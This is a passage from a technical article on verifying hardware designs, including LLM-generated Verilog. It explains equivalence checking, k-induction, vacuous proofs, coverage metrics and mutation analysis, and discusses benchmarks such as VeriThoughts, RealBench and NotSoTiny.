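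A real solver does much the same on thousands or millions of wires. It picks a value for one wire, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records which combination of values caused the contradiction so that it doesn't try that combination again. A single contradiction near the output can rule out an enormous number of inputs at once.

This is why a fault that few inputs expose isn't necessarily hard for a solver to find. The 32-bit comparator that always outputs 0 passes 1,000 random vectors almost every time. In a miter, `d` can be 1 only if the reference outputs 1, so the solver only has to find two equal numbers, which it can do almost immediately.

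### Circuits with memory

For a sequential circuit, the solver has to find a sequence of inputs. Bounded model checking, which dates from 1999, makes one copy of the miter's logic for each clock cycle and connects the copies so that the register values computed in one cycle are the starting values for the next.

Let $s_t$ be the contents of all the registers in both designs after $t$ cycles, $x_t$ the input at cycle $t$, and $d_t$ the miter's output at that cycle. Write $T(s_{t-1}, x_t, s_t)$ for the condition that the circuit's logic takes the registers from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ on that input. A search up to cycle $k$ gives the solver this formula:

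$$\text{Reset}(s_0) \land T(s_0, x_1, s_1) \land \dots \land T(s_{k-1}, x_k, s_k) \land (d_1 \lor \dots \lor d_k).$$

It is satisfiable exactly when some input sequence of at most $k$ cycles, starting from reset, makes the outputs differ.

When the solver compares the detector for two consecutive 1s with the candidate that starts over after each pair, it finds no difference with $k = 2$, but with $k = 3$ it returns the sequence 1, 1, 1, on which their outputs differ.

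If bounded model checking finds no counterexample, it has ruled out failures in every permitted sequence up to its bound, but not in longer ones. A simulated testbench might follow one path for thousands of cycles, while bounded model checking follows every path for perhaps a few dozen, so each can find bugs that the other misses. Neither is likely to find the fault in the tick counter with the 16-bit register. Bounded model checking would need a formula with 65,536 copies of the logic to reach it.

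### Proving that designs agree forever

To cover every cycle, an equivalence checker can use k-induction, which consists of two proofs:

- **Base case:** starting from reset, the outputs agree in each of the first $k$ cycles.
- **Inductive step:** if the outputs agree for any $k$ cycles in a row, they also agree in the next one. The registers can hold any values at all at the start of those cycles.

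The base case is bounded model checking with bound $k$. For the inductive step, the solver drops the reset condition and looks for a run with

$$\lnot d_1 \land \dots \land \lnot d_k \land d_{k+1}.$$

If no such run exists, the step holds. The base case shows that the outputs agree in cycles 1 to $k$, and applying the step repeatedly extends the agreement to cycle $k+1$, then $k+2$, and so on without end. Both parts are needed, because the base case doesn't cover later cycles, and the step shows only that agreement can't end once it has lasted $k$ cycles, not that the outputs ever agree.

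The inductive step can fail even when the designs are identical. This circuit delays a bit by two enabled clock cycles:

```verilog
module delay2 (input clk, input reset, input en, input x,
               output reg b);
  reg a;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)   begin a <= 0; b <= 0; end
    else if (en) begin a <= x; b <= a; end
endmodule
```

Suppose the candidate is an exact copy of the reference. In the inductive step, the solver can start with `a` at 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and with both outputs at 0. It can keep `en` off for $k$ cycles, during which the outputs agree, and then turn `en` on. The differing bits move to the outputs, and the step fails. This works for every $k$, so basic k-induction can never prove the circuit equivalent to itself.

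The two copies can't reach that state after a reset, because both versions of `a` always load the same bit. An engineer can fix the proof by adding a second claim, that the two `a` registers always hold the same value. Together, the two claims pass the step with $k = 1$. The engineer can instead exclude runs in which the registers return to an earlier combination of values. This rules out runs that stay in the same state while `en` is off, so $k = 2$ is enough. In larger circuits, though, the necessary $k$ can be impractically large.

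The tick counter also fails the inductive step, but here the bug is real. The solver starts both counters at 65,535, and on the next tick the reference goes to 65,536 and the candidate goes to 0. Any circuit that runs long enough without a reset will reach this state. In both examples the solver reports a failed step and a starting state, and someone still has to work out whether the circuit can reach that state.

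### Three verdicts

An equivalence check can therefore end in one of three ways:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No input makes the outputs differ, and the circuits have no memory | Proved equal |
| The base case and the inductive step both hold | Proved equal |
| The solver finds an input sequence from reset on which the outputs differ | Shown different |
| The solver finds no difference within $k$ cycles | Undecided after cycle $k$ |
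| The inductive step fails | Undecided |
| The solver runs out of time or memory | Undecided |

"Not proved equal" covers both designs that differ from the reference and designs the check could not decide, so treating it as "wrong" rejects every undecided design, including any that are correct. A genuine counterexample shows only that the candidate differs from the reference. The candidate may still be correct if the specification allows both behaviours or if the reference itself violates the specification.

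### VeriThoughts, a benchmark scored by proof

In *VeriThoughts*, Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues (2025) built a training set and a benchmark around equivalence checking. They started with about 25,000 existing Verilog files and had a Gemini model write a question for each one. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote new Verilog from the question alone. Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, built a miter from each original file and its new version and ran a SAT solver on it. This produced over 20,000 training examples and a benchmark of 291 questions.

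Yubeaton and colleagues describe formal verification as proving equivalence for all possible input combinations. Their check does this for circuits without memory, but for sequential circuits their published script sets every register to zero and searches only 50 time steps. The script also turns the clock into an ordinary signal. Each rising edge then takes one step at 0 and one at 1, so 50 steps allow only about 25 clock cycles, far too few to expose the faulty tick counter.

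Starting from all zeros could also cause false rejects. Some state machines use a separate bit for each state, with exactly one bit on at a time, so all zeros isn't a valid state. The script doesn't make the solver apply reset first, so the solver could run such a machine from all zeros and find a difference that would never appear after a reset.

Each example gets a 1 if the check finds every sub-module equivalent to its counterpart, and a 0 otherwise. There is no label for "undecided". A design could also get a 0 because it divides the work among its sub-modules differently, even if the complete circuit behaves identically.

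A human expert examined 50 random examples with each label. The expert found no errors in the 50 that the check had accepted, which by the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to about 6%. The 50 with a 0 were more surprising:

| What the expert found | Examples out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The question misdescribed the original code, and the new design followed the question | 33 |
| The question was accurate, and the new design was wrong | 8 |
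| Both were wrong | 9 |

In two thirds of the examples that failed the check, the generated design did what the question asked. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be between about half and just over three quarters.

The rate is probably this high because a language model wrote the questions, and it should be lower on benchmarks with carefully written specifications. The 291 benchmark questions also seem to be of much higher quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98.3% pass@10 on them, so the check accepted at least one design for at least 98% of the questions.

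A training experiment also suggests that much of the rejected code was correct. Yubeaton and colleagues trained one model on examples that had passed the check and another on examples that had failed it, using DeepSeek's rejected code as the answers. The second model scored 82.8% pass@1 on the benchmark, compared with 75.5% for the first. But the failed examples were also longer and included more sequential circuits, which may explain the higher score instead.

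Stricter checks don't always produce lower scores. OpenAI's o3 model scored 92.6% pass@1 on VeriThoughts but 74.4% on VerilogEval, which uses testbenches. The tasks are different, so these figures can't show how many wrong designs either check lets through. Collini and colleagues point out that equivalence checking takes more computing time than simulation and requires a trusted reference.

### Correct designs that differ from the reference

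Suppose a candidate multiplier gives every result one cycle later than the reference. An ordinary miter will report a difference within the first few cycles, even if the specification allows any delay. Because the extra delay is always one cycle, an engineer can add a register after the reference's output and ignore the first comparison.

Variable delays are harder to handle. *Forbench* (Yang, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiplier that takes between one and eight cycles and turns on a signal called `valid` when the result is ready. To avoid a false reject, an engineer might naturally try to prove that, within eight cycles of the start, `valid` is on and the result is correct in at least one cycle. But a multiplier that turns on `valid` one cycle too early, while the result is still wrong, can also satisfy this property, because the result is correct one cycle later.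 This is a false pass, since the next part of the chip may have already used the wrong result.

The miter has to skip any output that the reference leaves unspecified (X). Otherwise, the solver may treat the X as a 0 or a 1 and reject a candidate that outputs the other value. The VeriThoughts script contains no instruction to skip these outputs.

One of the VeriThoughts mismatches is a register whose original code has a synchronous reset. Gemini's question specified an asynchronous reset, and DeepSeek wrote one. The solver correctly reports that the two designs differ, but DeepSeek's code follows the question and the original doesn't.

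If a miter compares the circuits only at clock edges, and reset changes only just after an edge, the check could miss the difference between synchronous and asynchronous reset or show it as a one-cycle delay. The result depends on when the inputs can change as well as which values they can take.

**Forbidden inputs.** Here are two ways to choose between the numbers `a` and `b`, using one selection line for each:

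```verilog
assign y_ref  = s0 ? a : (s1 ? b : 8'd0);
assign y_cand = ({8{s0}} & a) | ({8{s1}} & b);
```

If `s0` and `s1` are both on, the reference outputs `a`, while the candidate combines the bits of the two numbers. The solver will find this difference immediately. If the specification guarantees that `s0` and `s1` are never on together, this input is irrelevant, and the engineer should add the guarantee to the formula as an assumption so that the solver can prove the designs equal.

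### Proofs about nothing

Assumptions exclude inputs from the proof, and a wrong assumption can exclude the inputs that matter. Suppose an engineer wants to check the tick counter when it is not resetting. On many chips a reset signal of 1 means "not resetting", so the engineer adds the assumption `reset == 1`. But this counter resets when the signal is 1. Under the assumption both designs stay at 0, so k-induction correctly proves that the 16-bit counter matches the 32-bit one, as it would for a circuit whose output is always 0.

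Engineers call such a proof vacuous. In an extreme case, two assumptions contradict each other, so no inputs remain and the solver can "prove" any property. Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues list other causes in *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA*. A property might describe what happens after an event that can never occur, or part of the property might have no effect on the result. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of properties could pass vacuously in early formal runs on new designs.

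The risk is greater when a language model writes the property or the assumptions, because perhaps no one has thought through what they exclude. Qayyum and colleagues argue that an engineer needs more than a "proved" or "failed" result to decide whether to keep a generated property. Their proposed framework tests each successful proof for vacuity and examines each failure to determine whether the design or the property is at fault.

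An engineer can check the assumptions by keeping them in place and having the solver search for an ordinary event, such as the tick counter's output reaching 1. With the mistaken reset assumption, the solver will report that this is impossible, and the engineer will see that something is wrong. This test catches assumptions that are far too strict, but it may miss one that excludes only a rare input, and that input might be the one that triggers the bug.

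### When the solver stalls

Müller and colleagues note that a SAT solver's running time can, in general, grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the solver can't always finish in a reasonable time. Real circuits are often much easier to check because the solver can use their internal structure. Two 64-bit adders may be built differently, but at each position both usually compute the carry from the lower positions. The software can prove that the carries match at one position and use that result at the next. Müller and colleagues also split the proof into parts for the arithmetic unit of a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions), and they report that this approach scales to 32-, 64- and 128-bit numbers.

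Their result covers the base instructions, which don't include multiplication. Large multipliers are the best-known hard case. A multiplier adds together many shifted copies of one number, and two designs can add them in different orders, so the partial sums in one often have no counterpart in the other. Even proving that a circuit for $a \times b$ matches one for $b \times a$ can be too hard for a general SAT solver at ordinary widths. The Arm engineers who had to split up their multiplication proof probably had the same difficulty.

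A timeout shows little about whether a circuit is correct, because timeouts depend so much on the tool. Yang and colleagues ran several symbolic tools, which represent many input values at once, on an AES encryption circuit with nearly 200,000 gates. One of them, VossII, couldn't simulate a single clock cycle in an hour. Their own tool, Forbench, simulated 100 cycles of the same circuit in 1.6 seconds.

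A benchmark that scores timeouts as failures penalises correct designs that are hard to prove, such as multipliers with an unusual structure. Leaving timeouts out of the score can let wrong designs go unpenalised, because they can be hard to decide too. It is safest to report the number of undecided designs separately.

### Proof in the form of a testbench

Hardware engineers mostly write testbenches, and writing exact formal properties is a different skill, as the example with `valid` suggests. Forbench is an attempt to make proof look more like testing. The engineer writes a Python testbench that sets inputs, advances the clock and checks outputs, but an input can be a symbol that represents every possible value.

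If `a` is an unknown number $X$ and `b` is 1, Forbench stores their sum as $X + 1$. An ordinary simulator would typically lose the connection to `a` and record the sum as unknown. When the testbench checks an output, Forbench passes the resulting expression to an SMT solver, so one check covers every value of `a`. An SMT solver is similar to a SAT solver but can work with whole numbers as well as single bits.

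For the multiplier, the testbench can wait for `valid`. At each cycle, the solver determines whether `valid` could be on and whether it could be off. If both are possible, Forbench splits the run into one branch that checks the result immediately and another that goes on to the next cycle. The check therefore happens the first time `valid` comes on, which the flawed property failed to require.

Engineers can also run a reference beside the candidate and compare them, much as in a miter. If the run starts from reset, a "safe" result from Forbench covers only the cycles it explored, as in bounded model checking. Starting from arbitrary register values instead, as in an inductive step, can reach behaviour that would otherwise take millions of cycles to appear. If the full problem is too slow to check, engineers can give some inputs fixed values, but a pass then covers only those values.

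Checking by proof takes much longer than running one ordinary test. For 100 cycles of Rocket, an open-source processor, Icarus Verilog took 0.02 seconds and Forbench took 10.81 seconds, but Icarus simulated only one input sequence.

Yang and colleagues also planted ten bugs in a small RISC-V processor, such as a "branch if not equal" instruction that behaves like "branch if equal". Forbench found all ten in 17 seconds total. An earlier method, which translates the processor into software and explores the paths through it, also found all ten but took more than three hours. The researchers limited the earlier method to one instruction and it still found every bug, so a single instruction can expose each of them. The times don't show how quickly either tool would find a bug that appears only after a long sequence of instructions.

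### Rewriting a circuit and designing one from scratch

Companies now use language models to improve commercial chip designs. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved the compute blocks of Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models, and how it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the AMD result. PPA stands for power, performance and area, the main things engineers try to improve once a circuit works.

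When a model rewrites an existing block, the old code can serve as the reference. Engineers can build a miter from the two versions and try to prove that they behave identically. Nobody has to turn an English specification into properties first, and the old block has often been through years of testing. However, a rewrite proven equivalent to the old block will also have any bugs the old block had. The proof is also harder if the rewrite changes the number of clock cycles, which is a common way to make a circuit faster.

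"Checked with Synopsys tools" could mean that engineers proved a rewrite correct for all inputs, ran a finite set of simulations, or did some of each, because AMD's supplier Synopsys sells both formal tools and simulators. According to Synopsys (2026), AMD used both the formal tool VC Formal and the simulator VCS on another GPU, the MI455X.

OpenAI also reports on optimising existing RISC-V processor cores and designing one from a specification. The original version of an optimised core can serve as the reference, but a core designed from a specification has no earlier circuit to match. The instruction set defines what each instruction should do but not how many cycles it takes, so a cycle-by-cycle comparison with another company's core would usually fail even if both cores were correct.

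Designers can instead compare the new core with a software model of the instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* describes VerCore, a core that an AI agent from Verkor.io produced in 12 hours. Verkor checked it in simulation against Spike, a standard RISC-V software model. Spike gives the right answer for any program run on it, but the comparison is still testing and covers only the programs and data that Verkor tried.

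Proof is also possible for a new core. Müller and colleagues mention an open framework that provides a formal specification of the RISC-V instructions and ready-made formal testbenches. An engineer has to connect each new core to the framework by hand, identifying the signals that show when an instruction finishes and what it changed. A mistake in those connections can make a correct core fail the proof or an incorrect one pass.

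## What coverage measures and what it misses

When engineers can't prove a design correct, they rely on simulation and need some way to judge how thorough it was. They usually list things that a good set of tests should do, such as run every line of the code, and measure what percentage of the list the tests did, which they call coverage. The share of all possible inputs tried is no use as a measure, because for a large circuit it is always close to zero.

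### Measuring which code ran

A simulator can record which parts of a design were active during a test. Here is part of a circuit that grants a request unless it is busy:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
  grant <= 0;
  if (req && !busy) grant <= 1;
end
```

Line coverage is the share of statements that ran at least once. One clock cycle with `req` at 1 and `busy` at 0 runs both assignments (the second overrides the first), so line coverage is already 100%.

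Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that occurred during the test. To cover both branches, the `if` condition must be true in one cycle and false in another, so the test needs a second cycle, say with `req` at 0.

Condition coverage measures how tests exercise the separate parts of each decision. `busy` was 0 in both cycles so far, so a design that left out `!busy` would have behaved identically. To cover that part, the test needs a cycle in which `req` and `busy` are both 1, so that `busy` alone blocks the grant. Coverage tools differ in which combinations they require.

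Toggle coverage is the share of bits that changed from 0 to 1 and back. *Chapter 2. Coverage Metrics*, in the manual for the open-source coverage tool Covered, warns that a signal can toggle every bit without taking every value. For example, a 2-bit signal that goes from 0 to 3 and back toggles both bits without ever being 1 or 2.

State-machine coverage is the share of a machine's states or transitions that the test exercised. The detector for two consecutive 1s has three states, for no 1, one 1, and two or more 1s in a row. Starting from reset, the input 1, 1 visits all three, but it can't expose the faulty candidate that starts over after each pair. A sequence that takes every transition, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, must include a third 1 in a row, which keeps the machine in its third state, and the faulty candidate gives the wrong output there. A tool that doesn't count transitions from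 a state to itself would report 100% transition coverage for the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, even though that sequence doesn't expose the fault.

Hardware engineers took toggle coverage from factory tests of finished chips, according to Electronic Design's *Complex Chip Designs Need System Level Scenario Coverage*. They borrowed line, branch and condition coverage from programmers once they started writing circuits as code.

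### A wrong result that nobody sees

This circuit should keep a running total and output it when `show` is on, but it subtracts where it should add:

```verilog
module running_total (input clk, input reset, input add, input show,
                      input [7:0] x, output [7:0] y);
  reg [7:0] total;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)    total <= 0;
    else if (add) total <= total - x;   // should be total + x
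  assign y = show ? total : 0;
endmodule
```

A test with four cycles runs all of it:

| Cycle | Inputs that are on | `total` after the cycle | Correct `total` | `y` | Correct `y` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reset` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `add`, with `x` = 5 | 251 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `reset` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | `show` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test ran every statement and took every decision both ways, so line and branch coverage were both 100%. The circuit computed a wrong total in cycle 2, but the design still passed because `show` was off then and the reset erased the error before `show` came on.

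Toggle coverage would have given a warning, because `y` stayed at 0 the whole time. But if the test turned on `show` after each addition and the testbench never compared `y` with anything, the output bits would toggle and the design would still pass, even though the wrong totals appeared on `y`.

To catch a fault, a testbench has to do four things:

1. Run the faulty code.
2. Run it with values that make the result wrong.
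3. Get the wrong value to an output.
4. Compare that output with the right answer.

Line coverage measures only whether a test executes a line of code. In the 1990s, researchers proposed observability-based coverage to also account for whether an error's effect reaches an output. Whenever the simulated code assigns a value, the coverage tool attaches a tag representing a possible error and follows it through the circuit. An AND gate passes on a tag from one input if the other input is 1, but stops it if the other input is 0, since the output is then 0 with or without an error. A statement counts as covered only if its tag reaches an output.

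In the four-cycle test, the tag on the subtraction stops in cycle 2 because `show` is off, and the reset removes it in cycle 3. The tags on the other two assignments reach `y` in cycle 4. Observability-based coverage is therefore two out of three assignments, or 67%, and it excludes the subtraction, which is the faulty assignment.

The calculation is approximate because a tag shows whether the possible error makes a value too high or too low, but not by how much. If `a` is 50 and the code tests whether `a > 100`, an error that makes `a` too high may or may not change the result, so the tool's answer is a guess.

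The method also doesn't account for the second step. Suppose the test adds 128 to a total of 0 and then turns on `show`. The tag reaches `y`, so all three assignments count as covered. But in 8 bits, 0 − 128 and 0 + 128 are the same number, so the output is correct despite the fault. Engineers can test all four steps together by planting faults and counting how many the testbench detects.

### A missing case has no line

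A model can also make a mistake by leaving something out. Suppose the specification asks for the absolute value of a signed 16-bit number, which can be anything from −32,768 to 32,767. The absolute value of −32,768 doesn't fit, so the specification asks for 32,767 in that one case. A model writes this:

```verilog
module abs16 (input signed [15:0] a, output signed [15:0] y);
  assign y = (a < 0) ? -a : a;
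endmodule
```

When a 16-bit absolute-value module negates −32,768, the result wraps around to −32,768. One positive and one negative input are enough for 100% line, branch and condition coverage. The code has no line for this special case, so a report on which lines ran can't show that one is missing. A thousand random vectors would also have a 98.5% chance of missing the error.

Functional coverage is meant to help with this. Engineers go through the specification and list the situations they want the tests to exercise, and the simulator counts how often each one occurs. In SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog with more features for testing, the list could look like this:

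```verilog
covergroup inputs @(a);
  coverpoint a {
    bins most_negative = {-32768};
    bins negative      = {[-32767:-1]};
    bins zero          = {0};
    bins positive      = {[1:32767]};
  }
endgroup
```

Each `bins` line defines one situation. After a thousand random vectors, the report will probably show no hits for `most_negative`, and an engineer can add a directed vector for it. Engineers can also define combinations in the language, such as a full buffer and a reset in the same cycle.

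However, someone has to think of each situation. A model that missed −32,768 when writing the circuit could easily leave it off the list too. And a situation counts as covered when it occurs, even if the testbench doesn't check what the circuit did.

### Coverage of the reference or of the candidate?

A benchmark author has to write the testbench before any candidate exists, so published coverage figures usually describe the reference. This can be an advantage. The reference for the absolute-value circuit might contain this:

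```verilog
if (a == -32768) y = 32767;
else if (a < 0)  y = -a;
else             y = a;
```

The special case now has its own line. If the tests never run that line, line coverage of the reference stays below 100%. Once the author adds a vector that runs it, every candidate without the special case will fail.

But a candidate can have special cases that the reference doesn't. The reference for the circuit that adds 1 is a single line, so any input gives it 100% coverage. The faulty version with `(a == 77) ? 0 : a + 1` has a branch that the tests may never take, and only a coverage report on the candidate would show that they missed it. Engineers therefore learn more from measuring coverage on both designs than on either one alone.

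Line and branch coverage don't always help. The tick counter with the 16-bit register reaches 100% on both within a few cycles, and so does a correct 32-bit counter. Toggle coverage does show a gap, because only the lowest 12 of the 32 output bits are ever 1 in a 4,000-cycle test.

### RealBench: full line coverage and a formal check

*RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the testbenches of earlier benchmarks ran nearly all of the reference code. Line coverage averaged 99.7% for VerilogEval, 96.9% for ChipGPTV and 96.0% for RTLLM v2, although the worst case was 59.1%.

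Jin and colleagues used a commercial formal tool to check GPT-4-Turbo designs that had passed RTLLM v2's testbenches against the reference designs. The check failed for 44.2% of the GPT-4-Turbo designs. They don't separate undecided checks and permitted differences from real faults, so 44.2% is better read as an upper estimate of the false passes.

For their own benchmark, they took 60 modules from an SD card controller, two encryption cores and a RISC-V processor. The modules average 241 lines of code, compared with 46 in RTLLM v2. The researchers wrote the testbenches by hand until line coverage of every reference was 100%, and also ran the formal check on the generated designs:

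| Model | Passed the testbench | Proved equivalent | Share of passing designs not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

A testbench can run every line of the reference and still accept many designs that don't match it. For GPT-4-Turbo, 53% of passing designs lacked a proof on the testbenches with 100% line coverage, compared with 44% on those with 96%. The RealBench tasks are much harder, so this difference doesn't mean that extra coverage made the tests worse.

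All five models faced the same tests, so the differences between them must depend a lot on what kinds of mistakes each model makes, which the coverage figure doesn't measure. The zero for o1-preview is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jin and colleagues sampled it only once per task due to the cost, so its 13.3% is only 8 designs. Even if 31% of its passing designs were wrong in general, a sample of 8 would contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time.

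The meaning of 100% coverage also depends on how the reference is written. One of the encryption modules replaces each 8-bit value with another from a fixed table. Its reference has 264 lines, roughly one for each of the 256 values, so a testbench with full line coverage has to try every input. For a candidate without memory, passing that test proves that it matches the reference. If an engineer wrote the same table as a short formula without branches, a single input would give 100% coverage.

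### NotSoTiny: tests that check very little

The testbenches in *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) are much weaker. *NotSoTiny* has 1,114 tasks built from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures small circuits from many contributors on shared chips. The researchers removed one module from each design and asked a model to rewrite it using the rest of the design as context. Every project came with its creator's testbench.

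Between 95 and 97% of the generated code that compiled passed the tests, whereas more than half of the code that compiled on CVDP failed. Either the models did much better on these designs or the tests missed most of the mistakes, so Ghorab and colleagues looked at how much of each design the tests exercised and how much of it they checked.

The median testbench scored about 67% on a commercial simulator's combined measure of line, condition, branch, toggle and state-machine coverage. The word `assert`, which marks a check in a Python test, had a median count of one in the test files. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

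Counting assertions is a crude measure, as Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge. One `assert` inside a loop can check thousands of outputs, while ten others might all check something trivial. The count also doesn't show whether an error can reach an output, as observability-based coverage does. Still, when nearly every design that compiles also passes, the tests probably check very little.

The formal results support this. For the four best models, the equivalence check proved 19 to 23% of attempts correct. Qwen3-Coder, the best of them, reached 23%, and its code compiled 87% of the time. If 95% of the code that compiled also passed the tests, about 82% of all its designs would have passed, and roughly seven out of ten of those would have no proof of equivalence.

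Many of those designs are surely wrong, but probably not all. To see which tasks their script could handle, Ghorab and colleagues first had it compare each reference with itself, and they kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks that passed. Even on those tasks, the script could fail to prove a design correct if its registers differed from the reference's. The script could also pass some wrong designs. Its induction goes up to 30 cycles, and Ghorab and colleagues warn that it may miss bugs that take longer to appear.

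They also report a "partition coverage" of about 58 to 67% for the same four models. This is the share of a design's logic that the tool proved equal to the reference, so it measures how close the model came to a correct design, not how much of the design the tests exercised.

The model scores in both studies are out of date, and GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old. But a better model doesn't improve the testbenches, and researchers still use RTLLM's. The share of wrong designs among those that pass may have changed, since newer models probably make different mistakes.

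### What low coverage shows

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the tests never run a line of the reference, the author could replace that line with almost anything and the reference would still pass its own tests. A candidate that mishandles the case that line was written for can pass too.

Some code goes uncovered because it can't run in normal operation. For example, a careful designer may add a line that returns a state machine to a valid state after a hardware glitch puts it in one of its unused state codes. Ordinary tests will never reach that line, so an engineer has to decide whether each coverage gap is a missing test or a harmless exception.

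Engineers can also use coverage gaps to decide what to test next. In an example from an article by Siemens, which sells verification software, a project is approaching 95% code coverage but one module is stuck at 2%, probably because the team has overlooked a whole feature. If coverage stops rising for weeks while engineers keep adding features, they may have set up configurations or random inputs incorrectly.

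*FIXME* (Wan, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for AI models that write tests and other verification code. Experienced engineers improved the material for its 180 tasks, adding 25,000 lines of testbench code and 1,235 assertions, and functional coverage rose by an average of 45.57%. The assertions are important because higher coverage by itself only means that the tests reach more situations.

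Wan and colleagues also use line and toggle coverage as part of the score for model-written testbenches. A model can raise both numbers without checking any output against the right answer, so they are a poor measure of a testbench on their own.

### Coverage as a reason to stop testing

Chip companies also use coverage to decide when a design is ready for tape-out, which is when they send it to the factory. *When Do You Tapeout?* (EE Times, 2001) listed Motorola's criteria: meeting the coverage goals, completing the directed tests, seeing the rate of new bugs fall, running 40 billion random cycles without finding a bug, and reaching a certain date.

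Arm's criteria were more detailed by 2020. Slides by Chattar (2020) list targets of 95% for line, branch and toggle coverage and the high 90s for condition and state-machine coverage. The most important functional coverage items had to reach 100%. Engineers also had to explain every gap in code coverage, analyse the bugs they had found and get the full set of tests to pass.

Explaining coverage gaps is sensible, but a bad explanation can hide a bug. If the upper bits of the tick counter never toggled, an engineer could reasonably and correctly write that reaching them takes too long to simulate, but the tests missed the fault for the same reason.

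Teams often set the exact thresholds by habit. An engineer interviewed by SemiWiki said that most teams pass "magic" numbers from one project to the next, typically 95% code coverage and 100% functional coverage at tape-out. According to the same article, STMicroelectronics has a common target of 100% for both. Harry Foster, who runs a long-standing industry survey, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Complete?* that more and more teams had to reach their coverage targets before finishing.

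Some people in the industry doubt that coverage helps. In Semiconductor Engineering's *When Is Verification Done?*, Hagai Arbel, who heads the verification company Vtool, says that quite a few chips with critical bugs had reached 100% code and functional coverage, and concludes that coverage isn't helping. His examples show that full coverage is not enough, but to support his conclusion he would also need to compare those chips with ones that had lower coverage. If the chips with lower coverage fail even more often, coverage is helping.

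In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success, where the first manufactured version is good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most of the others needed at least one more manufacturing run, which engineers call a respin.

Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 320 people on such projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be roughly 3 to 8%, which is still well below the 2024 result. The longer trend is harder to judge because in 2024 the organisers changed how they recruit participants. First-silicon success was between 30 and 33% in most of the surveys from 2010 to 2020, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, but its *Functional Verification Study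 Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises against comparing exact values from before and after the change.

Foster doesn't blame the decline on any single cause. Logic and functional errors are still a major reason for respins, but respondents also report problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that a product can fail because of how its parts interact, even after the team has reached its coverage targets and proved its formal properties. For instance, if nobody thought to specify an interaction between the firmware and the power control, it won't be in the functional coverage list, and the RTL may have no line for it either.

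## Testing the testbench on known-good and known-bad designs

Coverage describes what the tests did, but an engineer usually wants to know how often the testbench gives a wrong verdict. The engineer can find this out directly by running the testbench on designs already known to be right or wrong.

A testbench can reject a correct design (a false reject) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). Running it on known-good designs gives an estimate of the false-reject rate, the share of correct designs it rejects, and running it on known-bad designs gives an estimate of the false-pass rate, the share of wrong designs it accepts. Researchers often write "false negative" and "false positive" instead, but they disagree about which is which. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "false negative" for a correct design that fails, while *PRO-V* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it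 for a wrong design that passes.

Neither rate means much alone. A testbench that accepts everything has no false rejects, and one that refuses everything has no false passes. Let $r$ be the false-reject rate, $m$ the false-pass rate and $w$ the share of candidates that are wrong. The share of wrong designs among those that pass is then

$$\frac{wm}{wm + (1-w)(1-r)}.$$

Suppose a testbench rejects 10% of correct designs and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If a model writes 100 designs and 40 are wrong, the testbench passes 54 correct designs and 2 wrong ones, so about 4% of the designs that pass are wrong. If a weaker model gets 90 out of 100 wrong, the same testbench passes 9 correct designs and 4 or 5 wrong ones, so about a third of the designs that pass are wrong.

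### Making known-bad designs

A benchmark usually has one known-good design per problem, the reference, and no wrong ones. Mutation analysis makes wrong designs out of the reference:

1. A program or a language model copies the reference and makes one small change. The altered copy is a mutant.
2. It repeats this with other changes to get a set of mutants.
3. An engineer runs the testbench on each mutant and records which ones it rejects.
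4. The engineer sets aside any mutant that behaves exactly like the reference.

If there are $M$ mutants, $E$ of them behave like the reference and the testbench rejects $K$ of the others, the mutation score is

$$\frac{K}{M-E}.$$

The rules for making changes are called mutation operators. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) uses a tool for Java programs with four groups of these operators: those that replace a constant, replace an operator such as `+`, modify a branch condition, or delete a statement. The same changes can be made to Verilog code.

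As with any other fault, a test catches a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters the circuit's internal state, and the altered state changes an output that the checker compares. For ordinary bugs, *Foundations of mutation analysis* (2014) adds an earlier step, a misunderstanding by the programmer, which mutants lack.

### Five mutants of one module

This module turns on `full` after 15 clock ticks with `en` on, and keeps it on until the next reset:

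```verilog
module fill (input clk, input reset, input en, output full);
  reg [3:0] q;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)             q <= 0;
    else if (en && q < 15) q <= q + 1;
  assign full = (q == 15);
endmodule
```

Here are five mutants and three tests. Each test resets the module, holds `en` on for some number of ticks, and checks `full` after every tick.

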